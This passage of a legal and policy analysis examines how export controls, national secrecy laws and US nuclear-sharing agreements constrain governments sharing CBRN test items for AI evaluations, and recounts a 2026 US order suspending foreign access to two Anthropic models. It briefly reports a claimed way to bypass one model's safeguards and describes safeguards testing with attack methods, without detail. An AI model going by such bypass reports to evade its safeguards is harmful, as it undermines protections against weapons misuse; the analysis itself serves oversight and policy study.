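The closest EU equivalent is Article 8 of the regulation, which controls technical assistance, including instruction, training and passing on working knowledge. It applies to help given abroad and to help given in the EU to visiting residents of non-EU countries. But the provider needs an authorisation only if the government has told them, or they know, that the related items may be for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for certain military uses. A European biologist could therefore train most foreign inspectors to grade a model's answers without permission, but she would need it if she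 knew that their government was developing a biological weapon.

Article 8 exempts assistance that a member state's authorities give as part of their official duties. A government AI institute could probably use this exemption for its training courses. The exemption would not cover the answer key, because sending listed technology out of the EU is an export under a different article.

The exclusions also fit AI tests poorly. A confidential question is not in the public domain, although published facts within it may be. If the answer key only repeats a journal article, the institute could send it anywhere. If the key combines several articles into a better way of growing the virus, the government could use the argument that the Haarlem court accepted. "How do you remove impurity Q?" is also a practical question, even if it is asked only to measure a model.

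US law would have been less restrictive for Fouchier's paper, because the US exclusion for fundamental research depends on whether the team is free to publish, not on the purpose of the work. A European laboratory might therefore need a licence to publish methods for testing AI models that an American laboratory could publish without one.

Charatsis also notes that it can be unclear who the exporter is. When a US journal sends a paper to reviewers in other countries, this second transfer may need another licence, and either the author or the editor might be responsible for it. In the H5N1 case, the Dutch government treated the author as the exporter because he could withdraw the paper at any time before publication. An institute that has given its test to a treaty secretariat may have no such control over who reads it next.

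The number of transfers could also become unmanageable. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. A typical AI test has more items than that, and an institute might run each item on dozens of models. Officials could not review every transcript separately, so the institute would need one licence for a whole programme of testing.

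National governments issue the licences, and they can disagree about when one is required. Fouchier argued that no other EU country would have required one for his paper, but the Haarlem court dismissed this as hypothetical. Governments can also control additional items. A regulation in the Dutch official gazette, the Staatscourant (2024), prohibits the unlicensed export of goods and technologies listed in its annex. An institute with offices in two EU countries might therefore find it easier to send a test abroad from one than from the other.

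### A permit for named readers

Enemark proposes a "permit for targeted export" for research like Fouchier's. The applicant would list the individual scientists who needed the findings. The government would license a transfer to those people only, then submit the findings to the support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention at the United Nations in Geneva.

The licence for the Geneva meeting already permitted disclosure to a limited audience, and the ministers' March letter listed release of the full results to a limited group as one of four options. Enemark overlooks the licence when he argues that EU law had left the Dutch government with only two choices, to censor the paper or allow its full publication. A European government seems able to license a selective transfer today if the institute asks for one. Enemark's procedure would make this more predictable, and its requirement to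 name individuals would give officials a clear basis for their decision.

The proposal suits AI tests better than scientific papers. Enemark acknowledges that a restricted transfer would do less for a scientist's career than publication, but test developers do not want their tests published. They would probably object to the final step, giving the answer keys to the Convention's support unit, because it would worry anyone who did not want all the Convention's member states to have them.

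### Secrecy laws in five other countries

A licence like Bleker's covers unclassified know-how. For the nuclear part of a test, the parties to a treaty also have to consider secrecy law. The US doctrine of born secrecy is unusual. The five countries below all protect nuclear secrets, but they differ on whether information can be secret before an official takes any action.

| Country | Privately produced information | Unclassified know-how | Release to foreigners at home | Who can authorise sharing |
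|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, for some nuclear information | Yes, by export licence | Mainly where someone suspects a weapons use | Ministers |
| France | Defence secrecy only after classification; a separate offence covers harmful disclosure to foreigners | Yes, under EU rules | Access permits for sensitive laboratories, plus EU rules on assistance | The classifying authority; the export licensing office |
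| Russia | Yes, once an official classifies it | Yes, by export licence | Yes | The government for state secrets; the export control service for other know-how |
| China | State secrecy needs an official procedure; the offence of supplying "intelligence" does not | Yes, by export licence | Yes | The responsible state bodies; the Commerce Ministry for most dual-use know-how |
| India | Yes, if the government restricts it | Yes, by export licence | No general rule like the US one | The central government and its licensing departments |

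Suppose a physicist at a private AI company works out from published articles how to get past a difficult step in making a nuclear weapon, and writes the solution down as an answer key. In the United States, the answer key would probably be Restricted Data as soon as she wrote it.

The United Kingdom comes closest to the American position. Section 11 of the Atomic Energy Act 1946 makes it an offence to communicate information that a person knows to describe nuclear plant or the processes in it, unless a minister consents. The offence applies whoever produced the information and whether or not an official has classified it. But the section deals more with plant than with weapon design, and it does not cover information that is already lawfully public. Ministers also must not refuse consent if they are satisfied that the information is unimportant for defence.

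The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 added further offences. Section 79 makes it a crime to disclose information that might endanger the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. Section 80 lets ministers ban the disclosure of information about enriching uranium, which they did in 2004. Both offences carry up to seven years in prison. The Act also makes it a crime, punishable by life imprisonment, for a British person to help a foreigner abroad develop a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. All these rules apply to private citizens, so sharing the physicist's answer key could be illegal if it concerned enrichment. If it concerned the design of the bomb, the main risk would come from a newer law.

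The UK's National Security Act 2023 protects information to which access is restricted or would reasonably be expected to be restricted. The second category resembles born secrecy because it depends on the information's content. But a prosecutor must also prove that the person acted for a purpose they knew or should have known was prejudicial to the UK, and that the conduct was linked to a foreign power. Sending a test to an ally with the government's knowledge would be very unlikely to meet these conditions. UK AISI's own staff face stricter limits under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers civil servants and government contractors.

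For unclassified items, Britain has kept a system much like the EU's. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) covers nuclear materials, facilities and equipment, as well as military and other dual-use items. Under guidance from the former Department for International Trade, the basic-research exemption covers only dual-use technology and does not apply where there are concerns about the end use, the end user or the destination. Section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 gives scientists some extra protection, since ministers may restrict communication "in the ordinary course of scientific research" only as far as necessary. A British scientist in Fouchier's position could have relied on that section. It is less clear that sending secret questions about weapons to another government is ordinary research.

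Sharing technology within Britain requires a licence mainly when a person knows or suspects that the recipient wants it for weapons of mass destruction abroad. Students and researchers from many countries also need government clearance to study certain sensitive subjects. Ministers can approve most exchanges, but they cannot release secrets that Britain received under its nuclear agreement with the United States on their own authority.

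**France** takes almost the opposite approach. Under Article 413-9 of the penal code, information is a defence secret only if officials have classified it. The physicist's answer key would not be a defence secret until they did so, even if it described a working bomb.

A rule in Article L213-2 of the French heritage code does depend on content. It permanently closes public archives whose release could spread information for designing, making, using or locating nuclear, biological, chemical or comparable weapons. Most other French archives open after a fixed period, even if they were once marked secret. Permanent closure is stricter than US law, under which the Energy Department can declassify Restricted Data. But the French rule covers only public records, so it could permanently keep researchers from seeing a French weapons laboratory's old test questions without affecting an identical set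 in a company's files.

France can still punish a private author who gives dangerous information to foreigners. Article 411-6 makes it a crime to supply a foreign power, company or organisation with information that could harm the nation's fundamental interests if used, disclosed or compiled. The information does not have to be classified, and the penalty is up to 15 years' imprisonment. The article explicitly covers compilation, an issue American lawyers still argue about. But a court would have to find a threat to fundamental interests, which is a much harder test than whether the information concerns nuclear weapons.

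French laboratories that do sensitive research can be designated restricted zones, which both French and foreign visitors need permission to enter. The authority that classified a secret controls its release. France normally exchanges classified information with other governments under a security agreement, which a secretariat attached to the prime minister's office helps to manage.

**Russia** has a long list of subjects that may be state secrets, including the design and production of nuclear weapons and their fissile material. Its 1993 law on state secrets lets officials classify information owned by companies and private citizens. The state must compensate the owner, and an owner who refuses to sign an agreement receives a warning that spreading the information is illegal. The physicist's answer key would therefore become secret by official decision rather than automatically, as under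 born secrecy, but the result would be similar if officials found out about the key before she sent it.

The Russian government decides whether to give state secrets to another country after an interdepartmental commission gives its opinion. Russia's 1999 export control law separately requires a licence to transfer unclassified weapons-related know-how to foreign persons, which can include foreigners inside the country.

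Formal clearance of their work may not protect Russian scientists. In 2024 courts convicted two hypersonics researchers from a Novosibirsk institute, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, of treason in closed trials. Their colleagues had written in an open letter that the institute's reviewers had checked the men's papers and talks and found no restricted information. The treason law also covers helping foreign organisations act against Russia's security, and since 2023 the maximum sentence has been life imprisonment. Scientists asked to write questions for an international test might reasonably refuse, even with formal clearance.

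**China** revised its law on state secrets in 2024. Information still becomes a state secret only through a legal procedure, so privately produced information is not automatically secret. The revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have some harmful effect if released. Test questions from a state laboratory could easily qualify as work secrets.

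China's criminal law is broader than its state secrets law. It prohibits unlawfully supplying state secrets or "intelligence" to organisations and individuals abroad. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court interpreted intelligence as matters concerning national security and interests that are not public, or that should not be public under the relevant rules. This is closer to born secrecy than anything in the state secrets law, because it can cover information that officials have not classified. It also covers more subjects than born secrecy, since it is not limited to nuclear weapons. But it applies only to unlawful supply abroad, so the physicist could in principle share the answer key with a Chinese colleague in Beijing.

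China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items, including technology and technical data, to foreign ones. The transfer does not have to cross a border, so the rule is close to the American one on deemed exports. Regulations that took effect in December 2024 set out the Commerce Ministry's licensing procedure for dual-use items. China's first Atomic Energy Law followed in January 2026, but it mainly concerns developing and regulating the nuclear industry.

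**India** passed the SHANTI Act in December 2025 to replace its Atomic Energy Act of 1962. Section 18 of the 1962 Act let the government issue an order restricting information about nuclear plant and processes, regardless of who had produced it. Nobody could then disclose the information or try to obtain it. As in Britain, information that was already lawfully public was exempt. The new Act also gives the government power to restrict nuclear information, but unlike under born secrecy, no restriction exists until the government uses that power.

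The Official Secrets Act of 1923 fills part of the gap, because its spying offence covers unclassified information that might be useful to an enemy, if the person acted for a purpose prejudicial to the state. A 2005 law on weapons of mass destruction restricts transfers of listed technology, including unclassified know-how, from India to people abroad, but does not count public information as technology. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade issues most licences, and the Department of Atomic Energy handles nuclear items. An Indian AI institute that wanted to send a complete CBRN test to London could therefore need permission from both, and a separate government decision if any of the nuclear questions were already restricted.

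## Sharing between governments today: joint AI tests, EU reporting and the June 2026 export order

Despite these laws, American and British government evaluators have tested the same AI models since 2024. Their public reports describe separate tests and do not mention either government giving the other a sensitive test item. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could also stop foreign evaluators by cutting off their access to the models, without restricting any test.

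### Joint tests by the American and British institutes

UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In autumn 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" in four fields. Their longer technical report adds that they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

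| Field | American test material | British test material | Who published findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Public questions | Not disclosed | United States only |
| Cyberattacks | 40 public challenges | 15 public and 32 private challenges | Both |
| Software and AI development | Public challenges | Private tasks | Both |
| Safeguards | Public methods of attack | Public and private methods of attack | Both |

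The American biology questions came from LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research, such as reading tables and working with DNA sequences. Many of the skills they test are useful for both legitimate and malicious work with pathogens, though the questions are not about weapons. Claude did significantly worse than human experts on every part of the test except reading tables, but with software tools it beat them on DNA and protein sequences.

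UK AISI did not publish its biology findings and gave no reason, so the omission is not evidence that secrecy law or export control prevented publication. The institutes do not say whether the American team saw the British questions or results. UK AISI also used private material in the other three fields, perhaps only to stop later models from training on it.

In the safeguards test, the American institute used HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that includes some about chemical and biological weapons. But this kind of test measures whether a model refuses to answer, and shows little about how much its answer would help someone make a weapon.

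The cyber results show a disadvantage of keeping the question sets separate. Claude solved 13 of the 40 American challenges (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). With so few challenges, the standard error of Claude's score is about seven percentage points (√(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.074), so the difference means very little. Pooling these challenges with Britain's 32 private ones would have reduced the error to about 5.5 points, assuming Claude did equally well on both sets. A short test is a poor basis for a treaty threshold because a model could score above or below it by chance.

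In December 2024, the institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Anthropic has described giving the US and British governments more sensitive material than they have described giving each other. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave the two institutes versions of its models without safeguards, records of known weaknesses, and detailed content policies. Those policies included specific prohibited requests and the criteria for evaluating them, which together closely resemble a test question and its scoring rules. The institutes were testing classifiers that Anthropic had introduced mainly to block help with CBRN weapons, so some of this material probably concerned such weapons. Anthropic does not say whether it needed a licence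 to send any of it to Britain.

Each institute worked under its own agreement with the company. A developer can therefore give two governments the same material even if they share nothing with each other directly, but the developer decides what each government sees.

CAISI has since gained access to more models while publishing less about them. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated those with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports, according to The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*. Gizmodo reported that CAISI would probably continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Allies may still receive its findings privately, but they can no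 longer rely on public reports.

### The international network's exercises

The American and British institutes also belong to an international network that governments launched in November 2024. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network is the closest existing equivalent to a treaty's technical body, though it has no power to inspect anyone.

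In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, use of several languages, and whether it invented facts not in a supplied text. A second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages with requests about privacy, crime and intellectual property. In 2025, a third tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

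The listed subjects of these exercises did not include CBRN weapons. The members did not say that the law had prevented this, and a new group had good practical reasons to begin with easier material. Llama's weights were also free to download, so no member depended on a developer for access. The exercises show that institutes from very different countries can agree on methods and run a test together, but the institutes have not yet tried this with questions that a government would want to withhold.

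CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI test AI tools that design biological sequences, with help from the network and from TRAINS, a US task force that brings several agencies together to test AI for national security risks. TRAINS could draw on government experts with security clearances. The network's foreign institutes could not have access to everything those experts know, so CAISI would probably have to divide the work between the institutes and TRAINS.

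### What developers must report to the European Union

The EU requires developers to report on their own tests, which gives it some information about dangerous capabilities without an exchange between governments. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". One of these risks, listed in the Act's recitals, is that a model could make it easier to develop or use CBRN weapons. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request.

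The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. CBRN weapons are one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Developers must normally send the AI Office a report describing a model's evaluations and their results by the time the model goes on the market. For each relevant evaluation, the report should include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

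For a weapons-knowledge test, those samples would be questions and transcripts. Five of 200 items is a small share, but the AI Office can ask for more. If a sample contains controlled American know-how about growing a listed virus, sending it to Brussels is an export. Most such know-how could be sent without a licence because every EU country belongs to the Australia Group, but it would probably need one if the virus had been modified for military use.

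Measure 7.7 of the Code allows for this kind of conflict by requiring developers to submit the report unredacted unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. A US developer could clearly rely on this exception to remove Restricted Data. It is less clear whether it could also remove unclassified know-how that it had no licence to export. Export-control statutes serve national security, among other purposes, so the developer would have a reasonable argument, but the AI Office could reply that the company should have applied for a licence.

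The exception is irrelevant to information the developer never had. Anthropic, for example, has never received NNSA's classified questions, so it has none to redact. A report to Brussels could include everything the company knew and still contain almost nothing about the most secret part of the testing.

The AI Act has no matching exception for a developer whose own government forbids disclosure. Article 78 requires EU officials to keep what they receive confidential, but this does not excuse a company from supplying it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply with its requests for information. A US company could in principle have to choose between an EU fine and a US prosecution, although the Commission would gain little by forcing that choice on a company that had cooperated.

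Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement to protect it. But if the AI Office forwarded controlled American know-how to Brazil, US law would treat the transfer as a reexport, which might need a licence from BIS.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. Developers may give the federal government access for up to 30 days, and officials may work with them to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order mainly concerns cyberattacks, and HSF Kramer notes that it expressly creates no mandatory licensing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the threshold for review is classified. If so, even a close ally could not check which models the United States considers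 dangerous enough to review.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 about a week later. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards, and it was open to the public, whereas only selected organisations could use Mythos. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model.

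Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21pm and covered the company's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had reported a way to bypass the safeguards, and that officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that the government had provided only verbal evidence of it, and that other public models could do the same things without a bypass. The dispute concerned cyberattacks, and nobody publicly alleged that the models had revealed CBRN secrets.

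On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), covered named organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A Brazilian engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos 5, but the British government could not.

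Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments and that access began to return the next day.

Critics objected to the process as well as the result. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to approve an "is informed" letter, though they review ordinary licence applications. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said assessing risk was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). Because CAISI had stopped publishing, outsiders could not check its assessment. In August a US Senate letter (2026) raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect".

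Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. This puts pressure on companies to take part in the review, although it is voluntary. In August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), officials met technology leaders to finalise the review, which was to cover only models whose developers keep the weights to themselves.

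### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce cited two legal powers. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

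Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of section 744.22 odd because the section concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person. The letter contained no explanation of how Fable would help anyone's military intelligence. It is also not obvious why a risk involving Chinese spies would justify denying access to a Canadian employee in San Francisco. Section 4817 fits a worldwide order better because it is not limited to those countries.

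Both powers are useful only if somebody exports something. A user in London typed a prompt, and a computer running Fable produced an answer and sent it to London. Anthropic did not send the model itself abroad, and the user never saw its weights or source code.

The strongest evidence against Commerce is its own earlier positions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Congress would have less reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

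Harvard Law Review adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it reveals nothing. It expects Commerce to respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If enough replies can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the model.

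The article compares this to machine-readable object code. Skilled people can sometimes recover the source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat showing it to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The argument is good for foreign employees in San Francisco but weaker for users abroad, because sending a program overseas can be an export whatever form the code takes.

Commerce could have relied on a different theory, which Harvard Law Review attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Under this theory, a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This avoids the problem of whether technology was released, because the user plainly receives the answer. It also matches Just Security's argument that a developer might be exporting military know-how when its model explains it to a foreigner. But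 the June letter controlled two named models and did not identify any dangerous answers.

The two theories would affect a foreign evaluator very differently. If only the answers count, no one would need a licence for UK AISI to ask Claude about hospital hygiene. A licence would be needed only if Claude explained, for example, how to get a listed virus past the failure at step 4 of process X. If access to the model counts, the hospital question would need a licence too.

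The published-information exclusion might also have helped Anthropic, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible. It seems doubtful, because users could query Fable but not download or share it. The exclusion would help even less with Mythos, which Anthropic had never opened to the public.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which makes a ruling on its legality less likely. The Progressive and Fouchier cases also lost their urgency before a higher court had settled the main question. Commerce could therefore use the same theory in another letter, and a developer's lawyers would have no judgment to cite against it.

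### Which government evaluators lost access

According to Anthropic, UK AISI helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The Economist reported that after 12 June it was locked out, along with government users in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain and the United States. Because Anthropic had shut the models down for everyone, at least some American evaluators were at first no better off than foreign ones. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that parts of the US National Security Agency had also lost Mythos 5.

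The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some of Anthropic's early testers could still use Mythos Preview, an older model, but did not establish whether UK AISI was among them. The older model would have been useful for developing tests but could not show what Mythos 5 could do.

Britain asked the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 26 June, American organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5 but allied governments did not, which put foreign evaluators at a disadvantage, though only for a few days.

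The Economist compared the cut-off to the McMahon Act, the 1946 version of the Atomic Energy Act, which ended wartime nuclear cooperation even with Britain. Full cooperation resumed only after Britain had built its own bomb. The comparison is apt in that both times a close partner lost access overnight to work it had contributed to. But Congress had voted for the nuclear break, which lasted more than a decade, while the June order came from one department and lasted 18 days.

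### Controlling the test and controlling the model

The June order left every test item exactly as easy or hard to share as before. UK AISI still had its own questions and could have sent them to any country that British law allowed. What it lacked was the model. For a treaty, the United States could restrict either one:

| What the United States withholds | What UK AISI can still do | What it loses |
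|---|---|---|
| The test | Put its own questions to the model | A score on the agreed test |
| The model | Read the questions and judge whether they are fair | Any score of its own |
| Both | Read what the United States chooses to report | Any independent check |

Losing access to a model restricts foreign testing more than losing access to a test, for as long as the loss lasts. When NNSA withheld its nuclear test, foreign weapons experts could still put their own questions to Claude. In June 2026, even a foreign government that had the full test and every licence it needed could not have run the test, because it had no access to the model.

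Restrictions on a test are easier to plan for than restrictions on a model. They depend on what the questions contain, so the parties can sort the items in advance and apply for licences. Commerce restricted the models Fable and Mythos by name, in a private letter that took effect the same day. A treaty that settled every question about answer keys could still fail if one party could withdraw the models in this way.

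The evaluator may also have secrets to protect from the developer. To test a closed model remotely, UK AISI has to send its questions to a computer that the developer or a contractor controls. Anthropic said in June that it kept customer data from Fable for 30 days to investigate misuse. Unless UK AISI had negotiated other terms, the company would have held a copy of any sensitive British question for that period. Sending the question to the United States might also have needed permission under British law.

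### Access since the order

Foreign evaluators lacked access to a model again in September, this time without an export order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, though comparable American organisations had it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain its decision. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations, but did not have Mythos 5.1.

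Later in September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that a senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". On this evidence, the obstacle was a request, so neither an export licence nor a treaty exemption from licensing would have removed it.

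Some American officials may dislike the whole idea of foreign testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web's account of his view adds that Washington could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. This is one analyst's reading, but it fits the September request better than concern about secret test questions does.

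On 12 October the British government announced that UK AISI would keep its access to models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he would not promise that the arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

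In response to the June order, researchers at the University of Surrey recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Anthropic could not have kept a promise to give UK AISI access once the US Commerce Department had forbidden it. A promise from the US government would have offered more protection, but only if it also bound the officials who issue such orders.

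## Agreements that let the United States share nuclear secrets with other states

An American promise of access to AI models would not let Britain read NNSA's nuclear questions. Much of their content is presumably Restricted Data, which the United States can share with another state only under an agreement for cooperation. It has made such agreements with Britain, the members of NATO and Australia, and tried to make one with Russia. Nobody drafted them with AI tests in mind, but they show which states can qualify to receive American nuclear secrets and what those states must promise first.

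### From the 1946 ban to the 1958 amendments

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), the U.S. Congress promised to share knowledge about industrial uses with other countries, on a reciprocal basis, once someone could devise "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive uses. The Act barred this exchange until Congress declared by joint resolution that such safeguards existed. The ban mentions only industrial information; for weapons, the Act relied on criminal offences, the gravest of which carried the death penalty.

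Congress never made the declaration, but it loosened the ban in stages. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a 1951 amendment let the United States share information on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing fissile material. The National Security Council had to recommend each transfer in writing, and the President had to determine that it would not endanger the country.

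The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed more sharing because Congress had changed its mind about reactors. Quist explains that the 1946 Act rested on the assumption that helping a country build reactors also helped it build weapons, so the United States should not do it. The 1954 Act supported such help and relied on safeguards to prevent military use. It kept the general ban on exchanging Restricted Data but made exceptions in section 144, including one for limited military information. The United States still could not share important information about the design of a weapon's nuclear components.

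Congress removed that last restriction in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik the previous autumn, and Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb. The amendments became law on 2 July, and the American and British governments signed their agreement the next day.

### What section 144 permits

Section 144, printed in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, permits five kinds of sharing.

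| Part of section 144 | Possible recipient | Permitted subjects | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Civil uses | Another nation | Refining uranium, civilian reactors, producing special nuclear material, safety, peaceful uses and related research | Nothing on the design or fabrication of weapons |
| (b) Defence | Another nation, or a regional defence organisation that includes the United States | What the recipient needs for defence plans, training, assessing potential enemies and compatible delivery systems | The recipient contributes substantially to mutual defence |
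| (c)(1) Weapons | Another nation | Restricted Data on atomic weapons | Mutual defence, "substantial progress" in developing weapons, and a need for the data to improve the recipient's own weapons |
| (c)(2) Military reactors | Another nation | Research, development and design | Mutual defence |
| (d) Verification | Another nation | What is necessary to control or account for fissile material and weapons, verify a treaty, or set international standards for classifying nuclear data | The exchange must serve the security of both countries |

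The Act does not define "substantial progress". The congressional committee responsible for atomic energy explained in 1958 that theoretical knowledge and a few test explosions would not be enough. A country had to be able to make a variety of weapons with its own laboratories, factories, test site and trained staff. Britain was the only American ally that plausibly met that standard at the time.

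The idea behind the rule was that a country which already had the bomb would learn less that was dangerous. But the rule also tempts officials to give help that they can describe as something other than disclosure. The political scientist Richard Ullman reported in *Foreign Policy* in 1989 that Americans had given French warhead designers "negative guidance" since the 1970s. The French described their plans, and the Americans in effect graded them by indicating whether the designers were on the right track.

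The weapons exception also has a purpose requirement that fits AI testing badly. The United States would have to find that the answer key was necessary to improve the recipient's bombs, but a treaty partner would want it in order to stop AI models from helping people build bombs.

Some information remains subject to export limits after it leaves the Restricted Data category. Officials can reclassify data on the military use of weapons, such as yields and stockpile numbers, as "Formerly Restricted Data", which remains secret despite its name. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* allows this data to go abroad only under an agreement based on the defence or verification part of section 144.

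### How section 123 turns permission into an agreement

Section 144 lists what the President may authorise. Section 123 sets out the procedure (on the same pages as the U.S. Code's *Effect of international arrangements*). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026) describes section 123's better-known use, permitting significant civilian exports such as reactors and reactor fuel. Civil agreements usually exclude all Restricted Data.

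For an agreement on defence, weapons, military reactors or verification, the steps are as follows:

1. Negotiators write a text that sets out the scope, duration and conditions of the cooperation. The recipient must guarantee that it will not pass Restricted Data to unauthorised people, or beyond its own jurisdiction, without American consent.
2. The Secretary of Energy submits the text to the President. The Secretary of Defense does so for some agreements that the Defense Department will carry out.
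3. The President determines in writing that the agreement will promote the "common defense and security" of the United States and will not pose an unreasonable risk to it.
4. The agreement lies before Congress for sixty days of continuous session, while the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses examine it. It can then take effect unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution against it.
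5. Officials decide what to send. Under an executive order of 1959, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy can jointly make the findings that section 144 requires for defence and weapons information. If they disagree, the President decides.

Congress has had less power to block an agreement since 1985. Before then, the two houses could block one with a concurrent resolution, which does not need the President's signature. They now have to enact a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so opponents would normally need two-thirds of each house.

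The President can exempt a civil agreement from some of the required guarantees if Congress then votes to approve it, but section 123 allows no such exemption for the defence, weapons and verification agreements. A treaty partner that would not promise not to pass on American secrets therefore could not receive them under these agreements.

The sixty-day period can last much longer than sixty calendar days, because the count stops during long congressional recesses. President Biden sent the latest amendment to the British agreement to Congress on 29 July 2024, and it entered into force 108 days later, though Britain also had to complete its own procedures. An AI developer might release several models in that time, so governments would need a standing agreement that covered new test questions as their experts wrote them.

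### Britain: weapons information in both directions

The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 is the broadest the United States has with any country, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The two governments have amended it ten times. It covers nuclear weapons, naval propulsion and "nuclear threat reduction".

Britain receives nuclear materials, non-nuclear parts, and information on weapons and submarine reactors, and gives the United States information in return. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says the arrangement has greatly reduced the cost of an independent British deterrent. It adds that neither country gives the other nuclear weapons or control over them, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would forbid.

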